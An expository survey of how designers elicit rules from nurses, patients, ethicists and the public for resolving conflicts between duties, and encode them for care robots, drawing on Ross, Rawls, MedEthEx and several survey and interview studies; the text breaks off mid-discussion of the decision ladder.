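# Eliciting Rules for Resolving Normative Conflicts from People, and Encoding Them for Artificial Agents

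## What a normative conflict is and what informants are asked to supply

A normative conflict occurs when two duties or norms apply to an agent and the agent cannot satisfy both. A nurse has a duty to look after a patient and a duty to respect what the patient wants, and when the patient turns down a treatment he needs, she has to decide which duty takes priority. People who work in a field settle such conflicts regularly, mostly without a written rule. A robot doing the same work lacks their experience, so its designers have to ask them which duty should take priority and when (elicitation), then put the answers into a form a machine can apply (encoding). Philosophers, psychologists and software engineers have each worked on parts of the problem, and much of the vocabulary comes from moral philosophy.

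### The robot and the refused medicine

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case. A care robot looks after someone at home. When its timer goes off, it tells the user that a medicine is due, and the user refuses. Giving the medicine anyway would override the user's choice, but the user may come to harm without it.

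How the robot should respond to a refusal depends on how critical and urgent the medicine is. A person with diabetes needs insulin, while a user who skips a vitamin tablet will hardly notice in the short term. An asthma inhaler is needed immediately, but an antibiotic can be delayed by a couple of hours. Under Townsend and colleagues' rules, if the medicine is critical and urgent, the robot gives it and calls for support at once. If it is critical but less urgent, the robot has about two hours. If it is not critical, the robot respects the refusal and counts it. After ten refusals in a row, it calls for support and resets the count to zero.

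Townsend and colleagues made up this case to show a method, and no nurse or patient supplied the answers. They leave the interviews to future work. The case illustrates what a finished set of rules looks like, but it is not evidence of what people in care would want.

### The terms

A duty is something an agent ought to do, such as preventing harm. Norms are a broader class that includes law and custom. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do the same. Queueing for coffee meets this definition. Taking milk in coffee is common, but it is only a preference because nobody insists that others do it.

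An informant is a person the designers ask how to settle conflicts in the domain, such as an expert, a user, someone affected by the robot's actions, or a member of the public. A factor is a feature of the situation that an informant treats as a reason for or against an action. In the medication case, the factors are how critical the medicine is, how urgent it is, and how many times in a row the user has refused. A verdict is an informant's answer about one described case, given with or without a reason. For example, a nurse who hears that a diabetic user has just refused insulin might answer "give it and phone for help".

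A rule specifies what the agent should do when certain conditions hold. Most useful rules have exceptions, and a defeater is the "unless" clause that states them. For example, when the user refuses a non-critical medicine, the robot does not give it, unless this is the tenth refusal in a row.

Small differences in wording can change what a rule does, even in a small example. In Townsend and colleagues' English version, the robot waits two hours before giving the medicine when the urgency is moderate or low. They also write the rule in SLEEC, a small formal language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. In that version, the two-hour limit covers only low urgency, so a critical medicine of medium urgency falls under the one-minute limit meant for inhalers. The two hours are also a deadline in the SLEEC version rather than a waiting period.

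Rules with defeaters are one way to record which duty gives way. Another is a priority order, in which a higher norm prevails over a lower one no matter how much of the lower one is at stake. If preventing harm always ranks above respecting the user's choice, the robot should push a vitamin tablet on a user who doesn't want it whenever skipping it does any harm at all. Townsend and colleagues recognize this difficulty and note that the harm in a given case may be negligible while the intrusion on the user's autonomy is grave.

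A weight avoids this. It is a number for how much a factor counts, so several lesser factors can together outweigh a greater one. But using weights means assuming that each factor contributes independently of the rest. Townsend and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that moral factors often do not add up in that way. In their own rules, for example, urgency changes what the robot does with a critical medicine but not with a vitamin. A sum that gave urgency a fixed number of points would count it in both cases.

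### Ross on duties that give way

W. D. Ross, whose account of conflicting duties is the usual starting point, did not think moral philosophy had a ready-made ranking of duties, which a designer might hope to use. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could help the victims of a serious accident by breaking the promise. On Ross's reading of Kant, the duty to keep a promise admits no exception for the sake of relieving distress, while the utilitarians of Ross's day would ask only which act produces more good. Ross found both answers too simple. He would break the promise, but he would say that a stronger duty had overridden the duty to keep it, not that the duty had ceased to exist. He called this a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand.

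His list of them, which he did not claim was complete, has seven entries: keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, doing good, improving oneself, and not injuring others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that he later included justice and self-improvement in the duty to do good, which leaves five.

Ross held that no general rules determine which duty is stronger. In his view, one studies the situation as fully as one can and forms an opinion, which may be wrong. He quoted Aristotle's line that the decision rests with perception, which the lecture slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* reproduce. The slides also assign made-up numbers to the duties in the accident example, 5 points for the promise and 100 for the life, so helping is by far the stronger duty. Ross offered no method for arriving at such numbers. He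 compared the judgment to one about a poem's beauty, which nobody deduces from a list of the poem's merits and defects.

He thought some duties start out stricter than others, however. The duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to do them good, and if keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good, he would not break it to bring someone else 1,001. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, describes the weaker duty as starting with a handicap: it can still override the stronger one, but only when more is at stake. McNaughton also suggests that some serious harms, such as killing an innocent child, may be so grave that no good could outweigh them. This would add a strict priority to a theory that otherwise weighs duties against each other.

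Townsend and colleagues classify the robot's reason for giving the refused medicine as preventing harm, or non-maleficence. On Ross's list, bringing the patient insulin looks more like doing good, which is the weaker duty, and forcing it on him looks like a possible injury. The name a designer gives a duty can therefore settle part of the conflict before anyone consults a nurse.

Critics have objected to Ross's refusal to rank duties. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that a theory with several principles and no reasoned way to weigh them is only "half a conception". Anderson, Anderson and Armen argue in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that a person who settles conflicts by intuition can rationalise whatever he feels like doing. Rawls's own remedy was a strict order, with basic rights above the distribution of benefits. Ross could reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that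 a massive benefit for the worst off might well justify a trivial violation of a right. A strict order is easy to follow, but, as in the vitamin tablet example, it goes wrong when very little of the higher norm is at stake.

The philosophical argument between Ross and his critics is still unresolved, but a designer does not need to settle it. A robot that runs on rules cannot follow an instruction to reflect and form an opinion, so someone has to do this beforehand for the cases the robot is likely to encounter.

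### Why the work stays inside one domain

That is feasible only if the cases are few and similar enough. Nobody can list all the ways keeping a promise might conflict with doing good across the whole of life, but in a care home the same few conflicts recur, and they differ from one instance to the next in only a small number of factors.

Some evidence suggests that people's knowledge of norms is tied to particular settings. In preliminary research, Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. The study asked about ordinary conduct rather than conflicts, so it supports the narrow approach only indirectly. Malle and colleagues also favor this approach for a practical reason, which is that a robot in a nursing home meets a limited number of contexts and its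 designers can tell it which signs identify each one.

Anderson and colleagues expect every field of applied ethics to have its own set of prima facie duties. For medicine, they start from a standard list of four: doing good, not doing harm, justice, and respect for the patient's autonomy. Their program, MedEthEx, handles one dilemma, which is very close to the robot's. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three of the four duties apply, and the team's coarse scales allow only 18 possible cases, which an ethicist could go through in an afternoon.

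Ross's worry applies even in a narrow domain. He held that the rightness of an act depends on its whole nature, so a feature that nobody listed can always turn up. In one MedEthEx case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because of long-standing religious beliefs. Anderson and colleagues hold that the health worker should accept the refusal, because the decision is fully the patient's own. The care robot's rules treat an antibiotic as critical and have the robot give it, whatever the user's reason for refusing. Townsend and colleagues note that a real robot might have to assess the user's emotional or cognitive state. Still, two careful teams chose different factors for nearly the same conflict and reached opposite answers. Designers who choose the factors alone can miss the one that matters most to the people concerned.

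### Stating rules and judging cases

The idea of deriving principles from people's judgments predates artificial agents. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding which of several competing interests to prefer. He proposed collecting the considered judgments of competent judges on particular cases and deriving principles from them. For Rawls, a competent judge must imagine each interest in a dispute as if it were his own before deciding. Rawls conceded that his tests of competence are vague.

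R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism because his method seemed to them to rest on what certain people happen to think. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replies that Rawls uses only judgments on which competent judges agree, and that any method has to appeal to a moral consensus somewhere. But this excludes cases on which people disagree, and in a real domain those may well be the ones for which the designers most need a rule.

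Expert systems, built mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, were programs that worked from "if, then" rules taken from specialists such as doctors and engineers. Their builders faced a different difficulty, because skilled specialists often could not explain well how they did their jobs. The difficulty of getting rules from them became known as the knowledge-acquisition problem. Townsend and colleagues draw on Jens Rasmussen's 1983 account of levels of human performance, which suggests a reason for it. Well-practised action becomes automatic and unconscious, and an expert who recognises a situation responds without reviewing the options. A nurse may know at once that this refusal is different from yesterday's but have trouble saying how she could tell.

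Designers can elicit rules from informants in two ways. The first is to ask informants to state their rules: what matters, what the robot should do, and when that would be wrong (the defeaters). Townsend and colleagues propose this approach and organise the questions with the decision ladder, a diagram of the stages of a decision. The resulting rules are readable, and informants can correct them on the spot. But informants can only state what they are aware of, and Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that the list of defeaters is not guaranteed to be complete.

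Informants can also judge cases, leaving somebody else to infer the rules from their verdicts. A question may describe one situation, or it may ask which of two options or two people to prefer (a pairwise comparison). Anderson and colleagues gave MedEthEx four cases with the right answers. The program inferred that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause the patient some harm or deprive him of a large improvement in quality of life. A later program, GenEth, uses the same method. Informants do not have to know their own reasons, which avoids part of the expert-systems problem. But someone must still choose the factors that describe the cases, and a program can learn only from verdicts on which the experts agree.

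The two methods combine well because informants can name the factors in an interview and then judge cases built from those factors. Neither method proves the resulting rule is right. Townsend and colleagues say they record what people choose and make no claim about what is morally correct. Ross was more hopeful, and treated thoughtful people's convictions as the data of ethics, once one has compared them and removed the contradictions.

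The whole procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a domain in which the conflicts recur, and the people to ask.
2. Ask them to state the factors that matter and the exceptions to their rules.
3. Ask them to decide cases.
4. Turn the answers into rules with defeaters, a priority order or weights.
5. Combine the answers of informants who disagree.
6. Write the result in a form that the agent can apply, whether a formal language or, for a language model, ordinary prose.
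7. Check the rules for consistency (they never demand incompatible actions) and coverage (the share of situations the agent may meet for which they give an answer the informants would accept), and go back to the informants where they fail.

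## Choosing the domain and the people to ask

Before anyone interviews a nurse, the designers need a list of conflicts to ask her about. They can draw up most of it from the robot's specification, because a robot can respond to a conflict only if it can detect the situation and has more than one way to act. The designers list what the robot can sense and do, then look for situations in which every available action goes against some duty.

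### Listing the robot's abilities

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, choose the domain of a care robot whose patient refuses a medicine. The robot can perceive whether a medicine is due, whether it has reminded the patient, and whether the patient has refused. Each of these three is either true or false, so the robot can distinguish at most eight situations. Its two actions are accepting the refusal and notifying a doctor. Its three duties are to benefit the patient, to prevent harm and to respect the patient's autonomy, and they conflict only when the patient has refused.

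The designers then write down how each action affects each duty. If the medicine only relieves symptoms, accepting the refusal respects the patient's autonomy but loses the benefit, while notifying the doctor secures the benefit but does not respect their autonomy. If the medicine prevents harm, the choice is the same except that accepting the refusal now allows harm.

Working through the list this way also shows which inputs the robot lacks. In both cases it perceives only that the medicine is due, that it has given the reminder, and that the patient has refused. It can't tell a painkiller from a drug that prevents a seizure, so it can't follow a rule that treats them differently unless the designers add an input, such as a label for each medicine in its schedule. The designers will find it harder to supply the patient's reasons for refusing. If informants say that a considered refusal should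 stand but a confused one should not, a robot that can't distinguish the two will have to leave that part of the decision to a person.

Any new ability can create new conflicts for a robot. Townsend and colleagues' robot can give the medicine itself, which raises the question of whether it may use force. That question doesn't arise for a robot that can only phone a doctor. Li, Milani and colleagues wrote 15 household scenarios for *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, and many of them depend on the robot having a particular ability. For example, a robot that overhears dinner conversation may learn that a guest is allergic to the food, and one that sees an accident may become a witness against its owner. Designers who don't want a care robot to become a witness can stop it from keeping recordings.

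Li and colleagues used a checklist of ten norms, including safety, privacy, honesty and loyalty to the owner, and wrote scenarios in which two or three of them conflict. Such a checklist helps, but someone has to choose what goes on it. Awad and colleagues assume that experts choose the factors, and concede that these choices are debatable and often biased. They suggest letting citizens propose factors for experts to screen, but leave the details to future work.

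### Five kinds of informant

Ethicists know the arguments, can find drawbacks in a principle that sounds fair, and notice when two verdicts are inconsistent. But they aren't elected and rarely live with the consequences, so their authority depends on how good their arguments are. They may also know little about what happens on a ward at night.

A practitioner such as a nurse can say which conflicts come up, how they usually end and which responses are practical. Her professional responsibility for the patient also gives her opinion weight in matters of care. But she may take current practice for granted. Some practitioners set limits on their own authority. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which kidney specialists prioritized patients' health and preferred to leave the social side of allocation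 to policymakers.

Affected people, such as patients and their families, know from experience what it is like to live with such decisions. Keswani and colleagues quote the argument that designers have a moral reason to consult anyone their system will affect. They also describe earlier research in which kidney patients and transplant recipients in Britain and Australia thought both medical factors and age were relevant, but differed on how to balance the benefit of transplants against equal access. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, whose worries about care robots centered on autonomy and trust. However, people with a stake in the outcome may favor people like themselves, and the frailest may be unable to give an interview.

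The individual user has a special claim to be asked, since it is her body and her home. Only she can tell the designers in advance how she wants the robot to treat her refusals. But her authority doesn't extend to other people. Li and colleagues asked whether a robot that had witnessed an accident should give evidence to an investigator. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated giving evidence only on the owner's instruction higher (5.40) than always telling the truth (4.71). Americans rated truth-telling lower when they imagined being responsible for the accident (3.99) than when they were not responsible (4.70).

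The general public has a democratic claim to be consulted, because it will live with the robots and the policies behind them. Awad and colleagues list the weaknesses of relying on the public: irrelevant factors can sway people, many will not know enough about the problem, and a majority can outvote the same minority every time.

### How the answer changes with the informants

Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, put the same questions to 1,267 people in Switzerland, including general practitioners, medical students, other health professionals and lay people. They described three shortages: 100 kidneys for 500 patients, 500 hospital beds for 2,500 people with flu, and 1,000 hip replacements for 5,000 people. Respondents rated nine principles for each shortage from 1 (totally unjust) to 7 (totally just), and the researchers counted ratings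 of 5 or more as "fair".

For donor kidneys, 83.8% of lay people thought it fair to treat the sickest first, and 69.5% thought a waiting list fair. General practitioners most often rated prognosis as fair, which gives priority to the patients likely to survive longest with the new organ (79.7%, against 74.5% for the sickest first). But when they had to pick the single fairest principle, they clearly favored a combination of age (youngest first), prognosis and drawing lots. After adjusting for age, politics and other differences, Krütli and colleagues found that the odds of rating prognosis fair were more than three times as high for general practitioners as for lay people, and nearly six times as high for medical students.

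The doctors also changed their ranking depending on the resource, and for hips they put the sickest first (84.0%). Lay people answered much the same way for all three resources, perhaps because they hold one general principle or because they didn't see why a kidney differs from a hip.

The makeup of each group also affects the answers. Older respondents were more inclined to favor the sickest patients for hospital beds and hip replacements, but not for kidneys. Krütli and colleagues suspect this is because older people are at greater risk from flu and worn joints. Respondents further to the right politically were more likely to think it fair to favor patients who pay towards their treatment.

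Krütli and colleagues compared their survey results with a 2009 article by Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel instead of surveying ethicists. The three ethicists reject both of the lay respondents' favorite principles. They argue that waiting lists favor the well-off and invite corruption, and that treating the sickest first ignores how much each patient would benefit. Other ethicists dispute the article. Swiss organ rules, whose drafters relied on an ethicist's report, put medical urgency first and expected benefit second. The study therefore shows a gap between the public and three particular ethicists, and others might have agreed with the public.

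The household survey shows a similar effect for culture. Li and colleagues analysed answers from 301 American and 435 Chinese participants, whom they found through online survey platforms. Each participant rated every possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are the mean ratings in three of the scenarios:

| Scenario | Robot's action | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
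| A guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| An emergency arises while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Someone asks for an opinion of an outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |

The two groups ranked the options in opposite orders in the bathroom and outfit scenarios, but agreed elsewhere. Both thought it best to tell only the owner about the allergy, and wanted the robot to ask for payment details rather than look them up in the purchase history.

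The largest gap in the table, on doing nothing about the allergy, may reflect different beliefs about the danger rather than different values. Li and colleagues point out that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. If that explains the gap, a designer could reduce it by stating the danger in the question. The Chinese participants were also about ten years younger on average and more likely to be women, which could explain some of the differences. Li and colleagues report on only 6 of their 15 scenarios and call the results preliminary.

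### Why the question must name the agent

A nurse asked what should happen when a patient refuses insulin will probably picture herself at the bedside, so her answer may not apply to a robot.

Two online experiments in 2015, with 316 participants in total, were the first to compare people's moral judgments about humans and robots. Participants considered a dilemma in which a human or a robot could sacrifice one person for the good of many. They more strongly expected the robot than the human to make the sacrifice, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

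Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found further evidence of this asymmetry in three studies. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that both Japanese and American participants put more blame on robots that failed to intervene. The robot's appearance may also matter. According to Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Malle and Scheutz found the asymmetry only for robots that did not look human.

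People may prefer robots that save more lives in these dilemmas simply because they dislike a robot that stands idle, since saving more people requires action. Sundvall and colleagues removed that possibility with a story in which a lifeguard has time to save either two drunken motorboaters who caused a collision or the innocent fisherman they hit. They ran eight experiments with 3,752 participants, and in the early ones people judged a robot more favorably for saving the fisherman than for saving the two motorboaters. The preference reversed when all the victims were equally innocent or equally at fault.

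The evidence closest to the care robot's case comes from four experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, with 2,150 participants. In their story, a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to medicate a patient by force. Participants were more willing to accept this from the human nurse, but they preferred either nurse to disobey and respect the patient's wishes. These results held regardless of how competent the robot seemed, whether the patient lived or died, and whether the supervision was fully automated. Even if nurses say they would give a critical medicine despite a refusal, the results are a reason to doubt Townsend and colleagues' rule that the robot should do so.

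In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) use judgments about a lethal military strike to suggest a cause for such differences. People less readily see an artificial agent as part of a social structure, so justifications that depend on that structure apply less to it. This might be why a doctor's order excuses a human nurse more than a robot.

The question also has to make clear what the informant is judging. Participants in *Ethics 4.0* (2023) found a healthcare agent who respected the patient's autonomy warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one who put the patient's health first, so asking which nurse they liked could produce the opposite rule from asking which they trusted. Researchers should tell informants that the agent is a robot, describe its appearance and abilities, and ask what it should do. They should also offer the option of handing the decision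 to a person, since earlier research that Sundvall and colleagues review found that people generally consider robots less suitable than humans for making moral decisions.

### Whether informants can settle what is right

Even a clear answer from well-chosen informants may be wrong. Krütli and colleagues raise this objection to their own study, citing David Hume's point that facts about what people believe do not establish what they ought to do. They add that majorities have often approved of serious wrongs. They reply that rules without majority support will not last in a democracy, and that clinicians may ignore principles they find unrealistic. That is a good reason to consult people, but it concerns whether a rule will work and does not answer Hume's objection.

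Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson are more selective about whose judgments count, since MedEthEx and GenEth learn only from cases on which experts agree. The case for relying on ethicists is that they have studied the arguments, so their agreement is less likely than a popular vote to rest on bias or misunderstanding. But it is still agreement in opinion, so it doesn't fully answer Hume. This approach also gives no guidance where ethicists disagree.

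Germany's 2016 commission on automated driving shows that experts can have trouble resolving a trade-off. According to Awad and colleagues, its members said firmly that a car must not distinguish between people by age or gender, but they were much less clear about numbers of victims. Their guidelines prohibit offsetting victims against one another, then add that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Awad and colleagues find this understandable, because choosing between two defensible sides of a trade-off is a heavy responsibility for any expert.

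In a 2020 proposal by the Andersons, Edmond Awad and Beishui Liao, experts decide which factors the questions may include, and the public's preferences can break the tie when experts cannot agree. To demonstrate the proposal, they took 16 dilemmas that about 1,200 people had answered on the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, and adopted the majority's choice in each. The resulting policy was to spare pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally, even when that meant saving one person instead of two.

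Awad and colleagues think this policy could help with the German problem by supporting the driver when the bystanders at risk are breaking the law. An ethicist might object that death is an absurd punishment for jaywalking. Under the proposal, she would need to have the experts remove legality from the list of factors early on, because otherwise the majority may give it more weight than lives. The respondents were also mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, and Awad and colleagues recommend a nationally representative sample for real use.

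A similar division of labor seems sensible for the refused medicine. The user can say how she wants the robot to treat her refusals, and nurses can say which medicines cannot wait. Care-home residents and their relatives can look for factors the designers have missed. An ethicist should challenge both the factors and the verdicts before they become rules. Whether a robot may ever use force is a question for law and public policy. The designers should record which group gave each answer, because merging the answers into one result can hide a disagreement between the nurses and the people in their care.

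## Asking people to state their factors and exceptions

The most direct way to learn how a nurse settles a conflict is to ask her. If the question is as broad as "when should a patient's wishes come first?", she will probably say that it depends, and a robot can't act on that. An interviewer learns more by starting from one concrete case and altering it:

1. Describe one conflict, including what the robot knows and what it is able to do.
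2. Ask what the robot should do.
3. Ask what decided the answer.
4. Change one factor, keep everything else the same, and ask again.
5. Ask what would reverse the answer.

The interviewer should change only one factor at a time. If the medicine and the patient both change between two questions, the interviewer can't tell which change altered the verdict. The last question is meant to find defeaters, which an informant may not think to mention.

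In an invented exchange, an interviewer tells a nurse that a care robot has offered a man his insulin, that he has refused it, and that nobody else is at home. The nurse says the robot should phone her. When the interviewer asks why, she says the man could be seriously ill by tomorrow without it. The interviewer changes the insulin to a vitamin tablet, and she says the robot should leave him alone. The interviewer then goes back to the insulin but supposes that the man is confused and no longer knows what the injection is for. She says the robot should phone her at once and keep him talking. When the interviewer asks what would make her accept his refusal of insulin, she says she would accept it if his blood sugar was already low, because then he would be right to refuse.

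The nurse is made up, but insulin does lower blood sugar, and a dose can be dangerous when the level is already low. Her last answer gives the designers a defeater and shows that the robot needs a glucose reading, which it may not have. Townsend and colleagues' rules for the refused medicine have no such exception.

### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Between January and July 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney when there are too few. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing the rules and had no existing ones to follow. The interviewer asked which features of a patient should count and which should not, then went through a list of nine features to check for any the participant had missed.

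Next, the participant chose between two patients in each of three pairs while thinking aloud. A short program built the first pair during the interview from two factors the participant had just called relevant, with one factor favoring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in an earlier study had found them hard.

Participants named many of the same factors but disagreed about why they mattered and how far:

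| Factor | Reasons to count it | Limits and objections |
|---|---|---|
| Age and years of life gained | Younger patients gain more and have fewer complications | Discriminates by age; two people would hold age only against much older patients |
| Dependents | The kidney helps more people | Unfair to people without children; may matter only if the children are young |
| Time on the waiting list | Shows urgency or long suffering; first come, first served | Some counted it only after about five years |
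| Smoking and drinking | Predict how well the patient will look after the kidney, or show blame for the illness | The past is past, especially after treatment |
| Criminal record | Serious violent crime should lower priority | Medically irrelevant; the justice system is biased |
| Obesity | Affects the outcome of surgery | May result from poverty or genes |
| Working hours after the transplant | May indicate quality of life | Most people rejected it |

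Almost everyone said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count.

People's reasons for naming a factor matter as much as the factor itself. Suppose someone joined the waiting list last week but will die within a year. Their claim is strong if people count waiting time as a sign of urgency, but weak if they count it because they think those who joined first should be served first. A designer who records only "waiting time" can't tell which reason applies.

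Ten of the 20 participants did not weigh some factor in proportion to its size, for example because they applied a threshold to it. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent is an enormous loss whether one child suffers it or two. Several counted waiting time only once it reached 5 to 10 years, which the interviewer had told them is how long patients on dialysis live on average.

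### Shortcuts, second thoughts and doubt

People given six facts about each patient simplified the comparison by ignoring factors they thought irrelevant. Seven also ignored relevant factors when the two patients differed only a little on them. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on a five-year difference in life expectancy. When all the remaining factors favored the same patient, people chose quickly.

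Participants used two main strategies for harder pairs of patients. Eight people based their decision on a single prominent factor, while four gave each patient points. One of the four counted three advantages for the first patient and two for the second, then added that she gave more weight to dependents and years of life. Some participants ranked the factors strictly and looked at the second only if the patients were close on the first. Others gave rules with exceptions, or defeaters. One valued waiting time but said that a patient with a year to live must come before someone with less need who had waited ten years.

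In the third pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve people chose A. One chose A because 10 years would let a child grow up before losing a parent, and another because A had waited longer. A survey would have recorded the same answer for both, although they would probably disagree about the next pair.

Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds during the interview about whether a factor mattered. One had dismissed working hours, then ended up using them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Keswani and colleagues think such people are still forming their preferences as they talk. If so, an interviewer should prefer the later answer, at least when the person can explain the change. A separate problem with questions about cases is that people give different answers when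 they just see the same case again.

Six people expressed doubt about their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their answer. An informant who lacks a fact may make different assumptions about it on different days, and so seem inconsistent even though her rule hasn't changed. The interviewer can ask what she would want to know and add it to the list of factors.

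After the three pairs, participants rated five descriptions of how they might have decided, such as following their gut or giving each factor a weight. Most chose weights as the best match, and "if, then" rules came second. But they could say only which factors mattered more, not how much more, and many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Keswani and colleagues learned more from the reasons people gave while choosing.

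### What this means for a model of the answers

Many programs that imitate moral judgments use a linear model. It gives each factor a fixed weight, multiplies the weight by the amount of the factor, and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + ...

The model adds up points for each patient, and the patient with the higher score gets the kidney. This misrepresents someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, because the model adds as many points for a second child as for the first. Some versions use only the difference between the two patients, so they treat "one child against none" the same as "two against one", though this participant would count only the first difference. The model also fails for people who count children only when they are young, since the weight of one factor then depends on another.

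Rules can handle thresholds and exceptions. However, Keswani and colleagues point out that covering every situation could take an unmanageable number of rules, and that each person might need a different set. They suggest applying rules first and using a weighted sum when no rule applies. More flexible models, such as neural networks, might predict informants' answers better, but it would be hard to check whether the predictions are based on reasons the informants would recognize.

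The interviews are good evidence that simple weighted sums don't accurately describe how some people explain their choices. They don't show how often such sums would mispredict which patient someone would choose, because each person judged only three pairs and Keswani and colleagues did not test any model on the answers. The sample was also small, all American, and mostly liberal on social issues. Choosing between two patients differs from deciding whether to override one patient's refusal, so the care robot's designers can reuse the interview method but not the factors.

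### Listing norms and recognizing them

Reading out a list after the open question helps because people recognize more norms than they can recall. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) tested both recall and recognition in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*. They showed each of 80 people pictures of four everyday scenes, from a set of eight that included a library, a restaurant and a beach. For each picture, participants had up to 60 seconds to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do.

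On average, people came up with between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. Agreement was high for only a few norms and fell quickly after those. In a second study, 100 other people read a list of 14 actions for each of four scenes and said whether each action was a norm there. Seven of the actions came from the earlier answers for that scene and seven from other scenes. Nearly everyone recognized the scene's own prescriptions, so the low agreement in the first study came largely from which norms people happened to type in a minute.

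But participants also accepted about half of the prescriptions that came from other scenes. Some of these may apply in both scenes, or people may say yes to anything plausible. An interviewer should therefore ask the open question first, then read out a list that includes a few items that probably don't belong.

Prohibitions were harder to get at than prescriptions in both studies. People listed fewer of them and recognized them more slowly and less reliably. This is a problem for a care robot, because a nurse who has never considered using force may not think to state the rule "never use force". Prohibitions also carried over more between scenes. Of the 80 most common prohibitions, 37 belonged to a single scene, compared with 70 of the 80 most common prescriptions. A designer could ask about prohibitions separately and reuse some of the answers from room to room.

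These studies cover which norms apply in a place, but not which norm takes priority when two conflict. Malle and colleagues do suggest asking people how strong each norm is, on a scale of ordinary words from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". For a nurse robot, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals. People would then correct this first list of norms as the robot proposes actions in a simulation.

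### From a principle to a rule

Interviews can give designers answers that a robot cannot follow. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, deal with this by tying each principle to something the robot can do. Their example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home.

The process starts with broad principles such as autonomy, privacy and preventing harm. For each principle, stakeholders name a proxy, something concrete that can stand in for it. The proxies for autonomy are the user's consent and instructions. The proxies for privacy are keeping people from seeing the user undressed and protecting personal data. Engineers then list the robot's capabilities, and the group connects them to the proxies by asking what each principle protects in this setting and how the robot could put it into practice. Speech recognition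 connects to autonomy because it lets the robot hear instructions and consent. This connection leads to a first rule, that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

For the refused medicine, the chain could run from autonomy to consent to speech recognition, and end in a rule that the robot holds back when it hears a refusal. But a proxy is always narrower than its principle. Under this rule, a confused man's "no" counts as a refusal even if he hasn't understood the question. Townsend and colleagues accept this limit and say that rules about privacy will not capture everything privacy means.

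The group next checks whether the first rule could conflict with another principle. Opening the curtains while the user is undressed would expose him to the neighbors, so the group adds a defeater. If he is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why. But the refusal may upset him and so threaten his psychological health, so the group adds a second defeater. If he is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even though he is undressed.

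At every step, the group records which principles the change helps and which it harms. The first defeater helps privacy at the expense of autonomy and psychological health, and the second does the reverse. The group repeats the process until another exception would no longer make them more confident in the rule. Townsend and colleagues mention that they left out an exception for nighttime with the lights off, when the robot could open the curtains without exposing anyone.

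A carer might object to the second defeater because it leaves a distressed and undressed man in front of an open window when the robot could have brought him a dressing gown. Townsend and colleagues call their 2022 process a proof of concept and don't report who took part or what each person said. So the example shows how to refine a rule, but not whether carers would accept this one.

### The decision ladder

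Townsend and colleagues (2025) apply the decision ladder to the case of the refused medicine. The ladder organizes the questions by the stages of a decision. Its left side goes up from an alert, through gathering information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker predicts consequences and compares options against goals. The right side comes down from the chosen goal, through the state she wants to bring about, to tasks and procedures.

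If an experienced nurse goes straight from diagnosis to action, an interviewer with the diagram can see which stages she skipped and ask about them.

In the medication case, the alert is the robot's timer, and a first version of the ladder has only two diagnoses, critical and not critical. Asking when each response would be wrong splits them into four:

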